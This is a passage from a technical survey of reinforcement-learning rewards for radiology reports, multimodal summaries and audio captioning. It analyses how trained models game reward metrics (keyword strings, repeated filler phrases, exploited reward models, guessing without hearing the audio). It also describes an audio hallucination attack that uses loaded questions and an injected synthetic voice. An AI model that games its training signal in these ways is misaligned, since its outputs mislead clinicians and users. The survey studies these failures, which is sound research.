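The RadGraph reward cut reports to less than half their length and improved only RadGraph F1, which the other three rewards improved more. This may be partly because training used a strict version of the metric, which requires relations to match, while the test used a more lenient one.

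The strict version may also explain the short reports. As with the F1 reward for objects, an extra finding raises expected F1 only if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. Stock statements such as "no pneumothorax" match often, but an unusual finding rarely matches exactly in both location and severity, so leaving it out may give a higher expected F1. The large drop in CheXbert F1 fits this explanation.

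The model trained with RadCliQ as its reward ranked first on four of the seven metrics. One of the four was RadCliQ itself, and two others measure things that RadCliQ includes. The gain on GREEN is better evidence because GREEN was not part of any reward. GREEN can favour longer reports, but this model's reports were shorter than before. Training with GLEU worked almost as well, although GLEU only counts overlapping word sequences and has no medical component.

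### Why word overlap can be the safer reward

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which RadGraph F1 ranks a string of keywords above a readable report. The reference report describes clear lungs, a normal heart and intact bones, with no effusion or pneumonia. A fluent report with the same findings scores 0.50 on RadGraph F1 and 0.167 on BLEU, while a string of keywords that begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no" scores 0.75 and 0.029. If these were the only two outputs in a GRPO group, a RadGraph F1 reward would reinforce the keywords, and a BLEU reward would reinforce the fluent report.

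BLEU is harder to exploit in this way because it checks word order and penalises reports that are too short. It also suits radiology reports better than photo captions. Radiologists use many of the same phrases, so a report with the right wording usually has the right findings too, whereas two people may describe a photograph in quite different words. Guo and colleagues checked this by sampling four reports for each of 2,130 X-rays and computing GRPO advantages with BLEU-4 and with CheXpert F1, which compares 14 labels extracted from the reports. The two advantages had the same sign 76% of the time before reinforcement learning and 81% afterwards.

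They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each reward. The BLEU-4 reward raised CheXpert F1 from 47.4 to 50.6, while the RadGraph reward raised it only to 48.0. The RadGraph-trained model's BLEU-4 score also rose slightly, from 11.8 to 12.3, so it had evidently not learned to write keyword strings. The example shows a weakness in the metric that training did not exploit here, possibly because the KL penalty was roughly ten times as strong as the one for RadVLM.

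Word overlap has its own weakness, which matters more for hallucination. Suppose the reference is "The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion." Ignoring punctuation, BLEU-4 gives these scores to two made-up reports:

| Report | Correct? | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The lungs are clear. There is a pleural effusion. | no | 0.66 |
| The lungs are clear with no pleural effusion. | yes | 0.44 |

The false report differs from the reference by one word, so most of its word sequences match, while fewer match in the true report because it is a paraphrase. Training on BLEU-4 would therefore favour the invented effusion, much as CIDEr favoured the invented bench. A reward based on diagnoses would penalise this error. Training on BLEU is less likely to produce unreadable or very short reports, but it can still reward a false finding.

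### Rewarding the diagnosis

Guo and colleagues also tried CheXpert F1 as the reward, but training consistently collapsed early. They blame the reward's high variance, since changing one label can change the score a lot. However, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B successfully with a very similar reward, the F1 for CheXbert's 14 labels. Among other differences from Guo and colleagues' setup, they sampled eight reports per image instead of four.

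The CheXbert-based reward has the opposite problem to BLEU, because it ignores any wording that CheXbert doesn't need to identify a diagnosis. With this reward alone, BLEU-4 fell to about half its earlier level. Adding BLEU-2 to the reward in a second phase restored BLEU-4 without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

The next table compares the two studies' results on MIMIC-CXR. Precision and recall are calculated on the labels, with the radiologist's report as the reference. The studies used different labelling programs, so only the changes in score can be compared across studies.

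| Source | Reward | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | RadGraph F1 | 52.6 → 52.9 | 43.1 → 44.0 | 11.8 → 12.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | BLEU-4 | 52.6 → 56.9 | 43.1 → 45.5 | 11.8 → 14.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | Label F1 | 44.1 → 48.6 | 38.6 → 61.7 | 9.4 → 4.6 |
| Lu and colleagues | Label F1, then with BLEU-2 | 44.1 → 49.3 | 38.6 → 61.4 | 9.4 → 9.7 |

Precision, the better guide to hallucination, rose in every case, but never by more than about five points. The label reward mostly raised recall, and the formula for F1 suggests why. When a report's F1 is about 0.5, adding a diagnosis raises the expected reward if the diagnosis is more than 25% likely to be right. A model trained this way would be expected to report a fracture to which it assigns a probability of only 30%. This may be acceptable in a draft that a radiologist will check, but it is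 a poor rule for unchecked reports.

Even after training, about half of the labels in the reports generated by Lu and colleagues' model did not match the reference. Some of these may be real findings that the radiologist didn't mention, so this isn't a pure hallucination rate, but it is still too high to ignore.

GRPO gives "There is" the same weight as "effusion", although only "effusion" affects the diagnosis. Lu and colleagues therefore also gave more weight to words that strongly influence CheXbert's output for the diseases in the reference report. With the full training set, this raised F1 from 50.7 to 51.6 and BLEU-4 from 7.4 to 12.5, compared with ordinary GRPO. In about 36% of groups, all the sampled reports received the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. Selecting images on which the model's diagnoses varied reduced this share to 17%, and a fifth of the data was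 then enough to reach the same F1.

### Findings that support the diagnosis

A report can also contradict itself. *HERO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model trained with an earlier method wrote "without focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" and then listed pneumonia as a diagnosis.

HERO trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write findings as free text and then summarise them as 14 labels. Nine reward terms cover the quality of the findings, the accuracy of the labels and the agreement between the two. HERO computes separate advantages for the findings and the labels, so a wrong label doesn't have to count fully against a good description. It also gives more weight to medically informative words, as Lu and colleagues' method does.

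One of the nine terms scores each disease by whether the labels include it, whether the findings affirm it, and whether it is in the reference. These are the main cases in which the reference does not have the disease, with a correct diagnosis for comparison:

| In the labels? | In the findings? | In the reference? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| no | no | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | −0.5 |
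| yes | no | no | −1 |
| no | yes | no | −1 |

The term gives the best score for leaving out a disease that isn't there, as it should, but it also rewards consistency between false statements. A false diagnosis is penalised less if the findings contain an invented observation to support it. Similarly, once the findings wrongly mention pneumonia, the score improves if the labels repeat the mistake.

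The average of these scores, $C$, also scales the update for the whole response by

$$\phi = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5C}}$$

This scaling is meant to stop the model from learning from poorly supported reports, but it shrinks negative updates as well as positive ones. A report with $C = -0.5$ gets less than 8% of the usual update, so training does little to discourage some of the worst reports. The scaling still helped overall, raising the average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, from 0.734 to 0.773.

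The measurements in the HERO paper support a narrower claim than its statement that the method substantially reduces clinical hallucinations. The comparison below is between HERO and the same base model after supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

| Measure | Fine-tuned (%) | HERO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses with no support in the findings | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Diagnoses that are supported and in the reference | 57.4 | 59.0 |
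| Reference diseases diagnosed with support | 41.5 | 61.1 |
| Diseases in the findings that are not in the reference | 51.6 | 51.0 |

The model found many more of the diseases in the reference, but about half of the diseases in its findings were still absent from the reference. The number of wrong diagnoses probably rose, while their share of all diagnoses hardly changed, as with CapRL's longer captions. For every 100 diseases in the references, the figures imply that the fine-tuned model made about 72 diagnoses, including 31 that were wrong or unsupported, while HERO made about 104, including 42 such errors.

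Zhao and colleagues also tested HERO on 500 studies with human-assigned labels. HERO had the highest F1 when all label decisions were pooled (52.7, against 51.0 for the next best model, LLaVA-Rad), but LLaVA-Next did better than HERO when every label counted equally (38.4 against 36.8). The test makes it less likely that HERO had merely learned to suit the automatic labeller, but it does not replace having radiologists read the generated reports.

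Most of these results reflect radiologists' judgement only through the reference reports and metrics such as RadCliQ. The automatic scores in the tables can't reliably distinguish an invented finding from a real one that the original report left out, or identify which errors would change a patient's treatment, whereas a radiologist who looked at the X-ray could do both.

### Summaries and their sources

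*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit et al., 2023) rewards text-only summaries for faithfulness, using an entailment model's estimate of whether the summary follows from the source document. A KL penalty discourages the summariser from raising its score by writing very little or copying safe sentences. The summaries were more faithful according to both automatic metrics and human raters. Pasunuru and Bansal's video captioner also used an entailment model, but it compared captions with reference captions. Roit and colleagues could check summaries against the source itself because it was text.

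The source is harder to check when it includes video. Jia, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SUMMA*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to summarise video advertisements for a search system. The model receives 16 frames, a transcript of the speech and any text on the screen. It learns first from 400,000 machine-written summaries and then, with GRPO, from 100,000 human-written ones. With $y$ for the human summary and $o$ for the model's, the reward is

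$$R = \mathrm{BLEU}(o,y) + \min\left(1, \frac{|y|}{|o|}\right)^{\gamma} J(o,y)$$

where $J$ is a language model's judgement of whether the summary covers the key points of the human one. The factor in front of $J$ penalises length. With $\gamma = 1$, for example, a 40-word summary of an advertisement with a 30-word reference keeps three quarters of its judge score.

Fine-tuning on the human summaries gave a BLEU score of 0.41 and a judge score of 0.30. Reinforcement learning on the same summaries, with a reward that combined BLEU and the judge score, gave 0.48 and 0.38. The combined reward did better on both measures than BLEU alone (0.44 and 0.31) or the judge alone (0.38 and 0.37). But these tests use the same measures as the reward.

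Jia and colleagues also tested the summaries on a tenth of the platform's search-advertising traffic for two weeks. Advertising revenue rose by 1.5%, and human reviewers found fewer irrelevant advertisements. This is good evidence that the summaries are useful, but the test compared the whole system with the previous one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

None of these tests measures faithfulness. The instructions for the human summaries forbid invented content, and the method relies on a model trained to resemble those summaries avoiding it too. This is a weak assumption because the judge mainly checks for missing points. If a summary covers everything in the reference but falsely adds that a face cream is waterproof, the error lowers the reward only through BLEU, the length penalty and any deduction the judge makes.

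Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MMLDSum-LLM*, came closer to measuring faithfulness. Their model summarises long documents with figures, such as research papers and financial reports. During supervised fine-tuning, they give more weight to words that describe a figure or state a key fact. GRPO then uses the reward

$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{keywords}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{images}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{ROUGE}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{length}}$$

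The image term measures how similar parts of the summary are to captions that another model writes for the document's images. This rewards summaries that mention the figures, but it is a weak check on what they say about them. If the captioning model misreads a chart, a summary that repeats the mistake gets a higher reward. Similarity is also a poor test of details. "Revenue rose 12%" and "revenue fell 12%" differ by only one word, so they are likely to get similar scores. Image similarity also has less influence on the reward than keyword coverage, which has 2.5 times the weight.

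Zhang and colleagues recognised that higher scores on the reward's own components would prove little, so they also used a separate test that played no part in training. In this test, GPT-4o splits the generated summary and a reference summary into single claims and matches them. They describe the precision of the generated claims as a measure of factuality, but the test doesn't check those claims against the source document. It therefore counts a true claim as an error if the reference omits it, and a false claim as correct if the reference contains it.

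Its value depends on the references, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. Three models had to approve each reference, and people rated a sample of 600 at 4.7 out of 5 on average, so most are probably good. Still, claim precision measures agreement with another model's summary, whereas Roit and colleagues' reward measured agreement with the source. A more direct test would check each claim against the document and its figures, as the claim-based caption rewards do with images.

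A content-moderation system from September 2026 uses a different reward, which depends only on whether the summary leads to the correct decision. This makes sense if only the decision matters, but like other outcome-based rewards, it doesn't measure whether the summary is faithful. Suppose a video shows someone selling a banned drug, and the summary says the person is selling a gun. If both are grounds for removal, the false summary earns the full reward. A moderator who relied on it would be right to remove the video but would give the uploader the wrong reason.

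## Audio captioning and audio question answering, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have tried most of these rewards on sound too, usually some years after trying them on images. Most of the early work used Clotho, which has recordings of 15 to 30 seconds with five human-written captions each, and AudioCaps, which has about 50,000 ten-second clips.

### Captioners trained on CIDEr

In *A CRNN-GRU Based Reinforcement Learning Approach to Audio Captioning*, Xu, Dinkel and colleagues (2020) added reinforcement learning to likelihood training to get richer and more accurate captions. In *An Encoder-Decoder Based Audio Captioning System with Transfer and Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a captioner on Clotho with the likelihood loss and then with self-critical training, with CIDEr as the reward. Their best version's CIDEr score rose from 0.426 to 0.476, and its BLEU, METEOR,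 ROUGE-L and SPICE scores also rose. The system came third in that year's DCASE challenge, an annual competition in analysing everyday sounds.

But the captions often read worse. For one recording, the caption changed from "a machine is running at a constant rate" to "a machine is running and a in the background". For another, it became "a guitar is being played on a guitar in the background". The phrase "in the background" appeared in the captions of 155 of the 1,045 test clips before reinforcement learning and 765 afterwards. It appears in the human captions for only 302 clips.

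CIDEr may encourage this because it gives common phrases little weight. Using the phrase wrongly barely lowers the score, and using it at all matches a reference for more than a quarter of the clips. The phrase also implies that a sound is fainter than something else, which would be false for a guitar playing alone. Mei and colleagues did not check how often the phrase was false.

The broken phrases resemble the "with a" and "and a" fragments that Rennie and colleagues found in image captions. Reinforcement learning remained popular anyway, and Primus and Widmer (2022) used it in *CP-JKU's Submission to Task 6a of the DCASE2022 Challenge*.

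Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Audio Caption Fluency with Automatic Error Correction*, measured the loss of fluency with FENSE, a metric that compares a caption's meaning with that of the references and sharply lowers the score if a classifier detects a language error. They also trained a small network to delete faulty words from finished captions.

| Dataset | Training | CIDEr | FENSE | FENSE without the penalty |
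|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotho | Likelihood only | 42.1 | 45.0 | 49.8 |
| Clotho | Then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 20.7 | 49.1 |
| Clotho | The same, with faulty words deleted | 45.9 | 30.8 | 49.2 |
| AudioCaps | Likelihood only | 73.4 | 61.6 | 63.0 |
| AudioCaps | Then reinforcement learning | 84.1 | 21.8 | 62.9 |
| AudioCaps | The same, with faulty words deleted | 82.2 | 45.8 | 63.0 |

FENSE normally cuts the score of a faulty caption by 90%. If the faulty captions were otherwise about as good as the rest, this implies that the share of captions with a detected error rose from about 11% to 64% on Clotho and from about 2% to 73% on AudioCaps. Typical errors were "A bird is chirping loudly loudly" and "A door is being opened and closed and then".

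The results in the last column are just as discouraging. CIDEr rose by 6.6 and 10.7 points, but the captions came no closer in meaning to the references. Deleting the faulty words lowered CIDEr, so some of the gain had come from repetition.

In 2023, the DCASE challenge began ranking captioners by SPIDEr-FL, which cuts a caption's SPIDEr score by 90% if a classifier detects a fluency error. This discourages disfluent captions, but the classifier has access only to the text, so a fluent caption that mentions a dog bark absent from the audio incurs no fluency penalty. None of these studies counted hallucinated sounds.

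### A reward from listeners' preferences

Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, replaced CIDEr with a reward model trained on listeners' choices. It uses CLAP, the counterpart of CLIP for sound and text, to turn the recording and the caption into vectors. A small network reads both vectors and outputs a score $r$ between 0 and 1. If listeners preferred caption $y^+$ to $y^-$ for recording $x$, the loss is

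$$L = -\log \sigma\big(5\,[r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)]\big) + 0.1\,\big[r(x,y^+)^2 + r(x,y^-)^2\big]$$

The two scores can differ by at most 1, so without the factor of 5 the model could never predict a preference with more than 73% confidence. The last term discourages extreme scores.

For the public datasets, Hegde and colleagues used about 3,000 pairs on which all four annotators agreed. They also paired recordings with captions of unrelated recordings to teach the reward model to reject captions that didn't fit. They then used this reward, which needs no reference captions, for self-critical training of the captioner.

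In early runs, the captioner raised its reward mainly by writing longer captions. Hegde and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward of any caption longer than 13 words:

$$\alpha\left(1 - \frac{13}{\ell}\right)(\ell - 13)$$

where $\ell$ is the caption's length. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value for AudioCaps, a 15-word caption loses 0.11 and a 20-word caption loses 0.98. The reward model's scores only run from 0 to 1, so a 20-word caption has almost no chance of beating a short one.

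Annotators then listened to each recording and chose between the captions generated before and after this training. The table shows how often they chose the later caption, excluding ties, and how often the reward model scored it higher.

| Recordings | Listeners (%) | Reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps, ordinary | 48.0 | 51.8 |
| AudioCaps, difficult | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Qualcomm's own, ordinary | 53.4 | 64.5 |
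| Qualcomm's own, difficult | 59.1 | 69.9 |

Only the last listener result is clearly better than chance, given that each of Qualcomm's two sets had about 210 recordings. That comparison is also favourable, because recordings in that set counted as difficult if both of the original captioner's attempts had failed, and almost any other competent captioner would compare better with the original on such a set. More preference data seemed to help, since the listeners' figure on ordinary AudioCaps clips was 43.6% when the reward model had half as much data.

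The reward model favoured the new captions by more than listeners did on all four sets, and by about 11 points on Qualcomm's recordings. Training probably exploited some of the reward model's mistakes despite the safeguards.

Annotators judged correctness and naturalness together when choosing captions, so the results don't show whether the captioner invented fewer sounds. It did in one published example, a recording of men talking among bees, where the original caption described a person snoring and the new one described an insect buzzing.

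### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

By March 2025, researchers were also rewarding correct answers to questions about recordings. In *Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-Audio, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on 38,000 multiple-choice questions. The reward was 1 point for the right answer and 1 for the right format. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from MMAU, a benchmark covering sound, music and speech.

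| Training | Sound (%) | Music (%) | Speech (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Supervised, all parameters | 61.0 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 51.8 |
| Supervised, small added matrices only (LoRA) | 58.3 | 58.1 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, answer only | 69.4 | 66.8 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| GRPO, reasoning and then answer | 66.7 | 62.9 | 53.8 | 61.1 |
| People | 86.3 | 78.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

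GRPO beat the better of the two supervised versions by 8.1 points, even though Li and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each supervised run. With full supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on MMAU fell as the model fitted the training questions more closely.

Reasoning before answering lowered the average by 3.4 points, and it similarly lowered an untrained vision model's accuracy in *NoisyRollout*. Others have tried to make the reasoning more useful by rewarding it. Wijngaard, Formisano and colleagues (2025), in *AudSemThinker*, add a reward for keeping the reasoning close to a target length. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) uses sets of criteria that change over time.

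Li and colleagues took their training questions from a dataset about videos, changed the word "video" to "audio" and left out the pictures. Some of the answers may therefore not be audible, and on those questions the reward favours a model that guesses well from the wording.

### Answering without the sound

In *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) adapted the blank-image test to audio by replacing each recording with 30 seconds of silence and asking five open models the same questions. The models averaged 49.8% on MMAU, where guessing would give 25.5%.

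One of the five was R1-AQA, the GRPO-trained model that Li and colleagues had released. The last column below shows its scores corrected for guessing by Ye and colleagues' method.

| Benchmark | With sound (%) | With silence (%) | Guessing (%) | Share of above-chance accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.9 | 50.0 | 25.5 | 56 |
| MMSU (speech) | 61.6 | 42.7 | 25.0 | 48 |
| MMAR (harder reasoning) | 50.8 | 36.0 | 29.3 | 31 |

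Qwen2-Audio, the model that R1-AQA started from, scored only 38.8% on MMAU when silence replaced the audio. GRPO therefore raised accuracy without sound by 11 points, compared with the 15-point gain with sound that Li and colleagues had reported on an earlier version of the benchmark. Much of what the model learned seems not to require sound. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a vision model on blank images. The trained audio model still uses sound, since replacing it with silence lowered its MMAU accuracy by 19 points.

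He and colleagues then tried to train on questions that require the recording. They wrote 571,000 multiple-choice questions from existing captions and annotations, and gave them to three models with silence in place of the recording. A question counted as weakly dependent on the audio if at least two models answered it correctly. This included 55% of all the questions and 75% of those from CompA-R, a dataset meant to test reasoning about sound. Some of these correct answers were due to chance, since three models guessing independently among four options would produce at least two right answers about 16% of the time.

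They used these questions to train Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes text, images, video and sound.

| Training | MMAU (%) | MMAR (%) | MMSU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Supervised, all questions | 75.0 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| GRPO, all questions | 75.4 | 63.0 | 70.2 |
| Supervised, then GRPO on mixed questions | 74.4 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| Supervised, then GRPO on audio-dependent questions | 75.1 | 67.0 | 71.7 |

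With this much data, GRPO no longer beat supervised fine-tuning on every benchmark. It scored 6 points higher on MMSU, about the same on MMAU and slightly lower on MMAR. Li and colleagues' result may partly reflect their small training set.

The last two rows share the same supervised stage, so the difference between them shows the effect of the questions used for GRPO. Audio-dependent questions gave scores 0.7 to 2.5 points higher on all three benchmarks. On the MMAR and MMSU questions that need the recording, GRPO with audio-dependent questions improved the model, while GRPO with mixed questions sometimes made it worse. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that answer rewards improve perception when the questions can't be answered without it. However, both audio studies tested only multiple-choice accuracy, so they don't show whether the models hallucinate fewer sounds.

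### Repetition in long captions

Repetition takes a different form in newer captioners, which write hundreds of words about a recording and sometimes get stuck repeating a passage. This happened in 7.1% of captions from the base model of *AVoCaDO* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a captioner for videos with sound.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 107,000 captions and then ran GRPO on 2,000 of the same videos. They added up three rewards:

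- The checklist reward is the share of key points from a reference caption that the new caption mentions.
- The dialogue reward is an F1 score for quoted speech, which takes into account both the words and who says them.
- The length reward is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 4,096.

The table shows the effect of adding them one at a time. Total error is the rate of missed events plus the rate of hallucinated ones.

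| Training | Captions stuck in repetition (%) | Total error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 57.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.5 | 41.4 |
| More fine-tuning on the 2,000 videos | 2.9 | 43.0 |
| GRPO with the dialogue reward | 2.4 | 41.3 |
| GRPO with dialogue and checklist rewards | 3.9 | 37.3 |
| GRPO with all three rewards | 0.4 | 37.3 |

The length reward almost eliminated repetition without raising the error rate. Such a simple reward can work because a caption stuck in a loop usually runs on to the length limit. In the control (third row), the 2,000 videos did not help without the rewards.

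The lower error rate came from fewer missed events, which fell from 41.7% to 21.1% between the base model and the final one. Hallucination rose slightly, from 15.4% to 16.2%. The stage-by-stage comparison reports only the total error rate, so it doesn't show whether GRPO contributed to the rise. The checklist reward would not prevent such a rise, because it doesn't penalise false statements if the caption still covers the key points. Wu and colleagues did report hallucination by stage, and their question reward left it unchanged.

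*AVSCap* (2026) uses similar rewards for length, for preserving speech and for linking what is seen to what is heard. It gives no length reward to captions that are shorter or longer than a set range.

### AudioMap: filling in the blanks

In *AudioMap*, Rong, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni with a reward that penalises wrong details more than missing ones. They first fine-tuned the model on about 44,000 captions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, then ran GRPO with multiple-choice tests on each caption. A test might read "The melody is played on a ___", with the options piano, harpsichord, guitar, harp and "Not given". A text-only examiner chooses an option from the caption alone. The caption scores 1 if the choice is right, −0.5 if it is "Not given" and −1 if it is a wrong instrument.

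Rong and colleagues say this discourages speculation, but it does so only for quite unlikely guesses. If the captioner's guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing pays when

$$p - (1-p) > -0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.25$$

If a captioner's confidence that it hears the harpsichord is 30%, the expected reward is −0.4 for naming it and −0.5 for leaving it out. Naming a detail gives the higher expected reward whenever confidence is above 25%, the same threshold as in CapRL with four options. As in CapRL, an invented detail incurs no penalty if no question covers it. Giving 0 for an omission would raise the threshold to 50%.

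A second reward measures timing. Given the description of a sound, the examiner finds the time interval that the caption gives for it. The reward is the overlap between that interval and the true one, divided by the total time they cover. If a siren lasts from 3 to 5 seconds and the caption places it from 4 to 7, the reward is 1/4. The reward is 0 if the caption gives no time or an interval that doesn't overlap the true one, so guessing a time never scores lower than omitting it.

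Rong and colleagues compared this method with two other rewards, starting from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Omni-Cloze is a fill-in-the-blank test similar to the method's reward. For MMAR and MMAU, a text-only model answers the questions from the caption. TACOS measures timing.

| Reward | Omni-Cloze | MMAR | MMAU | TACOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 59.7 | 60.6 | 70.6 | 54.6 |
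| One overall score from a judge | 58.7 | 62.9 | 70.2 | 58.1 |
| Checklist | 61.1 | 61.2 | 71.4 | 55.2 |
| AudioMap | 64.6 | 63.3 | 72.4 | 57.4 |
| AudioMap without the heavier penalty for errors | 63.4 | 62.6 | 72.0 | 56.3 |

AudioMap's clearest lead is on Omni-Cloze, the test that most resembles its reward. It leads the better of the two alternatives by 0.4 points on MMAR and 1.0 on MMAU, and the overall judge did slightly better on timing. The choice of examiner made little difference, as training with similar-sized examiners from the Gemma and Mistral families gave 63.4 and 63.9 on Omni-Cloze. As with other detailed captioners, most of the improvement came earlier, when supervised fine-tuning raised the Omni-Cloze score from 28.0 to 59.7.

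Twenty-three people also rated the captions from 1 to 5. On average, they gave AudioMap 4.75 for detail and 4.38 for correctness, compared with 4.06 and 4.19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listeners therefore found AudioMap's captions more detailed and no less accurate, which is encouraging given how much guessing its reward allows. But the comparison with Gemini doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the fine-tuning, and average correctness ratings don't measure how many false claims the captions contain.

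### ACE-Cap: asking follow-up questions

*ACE-Cap* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026), from much of the same team, lets the system listen again before it settles on a caption:

1. A captioner describes the recording.
2. A second model, the composer, reads the description and asks about something it leaves unclear. The composer can't hear the recording.
3. A third model listens to the recording and answers.
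4. After a few rounds, the composer stops and combines everything into a final caption.

The reward uses the same scores as AudioMap's fill-in tests. Ordinary GRPO would give every question in a conversation the same credit, so Ma and colleagues give each one its own. Let $E$ be all the text collected, $E^{-t}$ the same text without question $t$ and its answer, and $R$ the test score. The credit for the question is

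$$u_t = R(E) - R(E^{-t}) - c$$

where $c$ is a small cost for asking. If the score is 0.6 with everything included and 0.4 without the question about the siren, that question earns 0.2 minus the cost. When two questions uncover the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both earn less than zero even though one of them was useful.

When MMAR questions were answered from the captions, accuracy rose from 58.6% after supervised fine-tuning to 64.1% after all stages of reinforcement learning. The largest gain, 2.5 points, came from training the model that takes in the audio and answers the questions.

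The extra rounds gave ACE-Cap no clear lead over AudioMap, which writes its caption in one go. ACE-Cap scored 64.4 on Omni-Cloze, 64.1 on MMAR and 73.0 on MMAU, compared with AudioMap's 64.6, 63.3 and 72.4. The test conditions were not quite the same, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.0 on Omni-Cloze in one paper and 57.9 in the other.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their reward cannot detect unsupported claims outside its fixed set of questions. They did not measure hallucination separately.

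### Tests of audio hallucination

*HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for audio hallucination, has more than 5,000 human-checked questions about speech, music and environmental sound. Another benchmark, *MISHAP-Bench*, followed in September 2026. The most useful results on reward-trained models are in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, where Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested R1-AQA and other models.

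Each model answered direct and loaded questions about sounds that were not in the recording. A direct question is "Is a dog barking?", while a loaded question assumes the sound is there, as in "How many times does the dog bark?" Some of the absent sounds were random and others were plausible in the scene, such as a dog in an outdoor recording. The table shows how often each model accepted that the sound was there. GPT-5.2 judged the answers and agreed with people 92.4% of the time.

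| Model | Random sound, direct (%) | Random sound, loaded (%) | Plausible sound, direct (%) | Plausible sound, loaded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 71.7 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9 | 59.7 | 22.0 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.6 | 68.7 | 28.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, told to reason first | 13.6 | 82.9 | 21.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni after DPO | 13.9 | 39.0 | 33.2 | 40.2 |

R1-AQA did far worse than the others on direct questions. Seth and colleagues did not test Qwen2-Audio, the model it was trained from, which may have done just as badly, so it is unclear whether GRPO was responsible. Training on multiple-choice questions may have contributed, because one of the options is always right and the model never has to reject the premise.

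Telling Qwen2.5-Omni to reason first improved its answers to direct questions but worsened its answers to loaded ones, perhaps because the reasoning builds on the false premise. Preference training worked much better. After Seth and colleagues used DPO with 120,000 pairs of answers, the model accepted the false premises of loaded questions about half as often. However, when asked directly about plausible but absent sounds, it accepted them slightly more often.

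The training pairs came from the same procedure as the test but used different recordings, so the improvement may not carry over fully to other kinds of question. The success rates cover only absent sounds, so a model that always said the sound was absent would get a perfect score. Seth and colleagues included questions about real sounds in the training pairs to prevent this, but the table can't show whether it worked.

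The preference-trained model also remained easy to mislead through the recording itself. When a synthetic voice at the start mentioned a plausible sound that wasn't there, the model accepted loaded questions about that sound 86.6% of the time, down from 96.7%.

The results on loaded questions suggest a risk for ACE-Cap, whose composer generates questions without access to the audio. If the first caption mentions a dog that isn't in the recording, the composer may generate a question about how far away the dog is. The model that answers was also trained from Qwen2.5-Omni, which usually accepted such premises before any further training, so its answer could add false details about the dog. Testing the captioner and the full system on the same absent sounds would show whether this happens.

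## How well the rewards and the hallucination measures agree with human judgement

Most comparisons between rewards use automatic scores, from CIDEr to models used as judges. A higher score is an improvement only if people also think the captions are better, and researchers have tested whether many of these scores agree with human judgement.

### Ratings of short captions

Rohrbach and colleagues tested whether counting false objects helps predict which captions people like. For each of 500 COCO images, three workers rated captions from five captioners on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then correlated the ratings with metric scores within each image and averaged the correlations.

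| Metric | Alone | With 1 − CHAIRs added | With 1 − CHAIRi added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.322 |
| METEOR | 0.269 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| SPICE | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.281 |

False objects evidently affect people's judgements more than they affect the standard metrics. But even the combined scores fall well short of a perfect correlation of 1 with those judgements, so they are poor guides to which of five captions people will like best.

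In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) gave captions for 500 COCO images separate scores from 1 to 5 for precision (accuracy) and recall (coverage). The overall score is the average of the two, minus penalties for problems such as bad grammar.

| Captions | Precision | Recall | Overall | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 |
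| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 |

The human captions were clearly the best, but CIDEr scored them level with the weakest captioner's. For a photograph of a burst fire hydrant, a machine caption that left out the rainbow in the spray scored 205.2, while a human caption that mentioned it scored 120.5.

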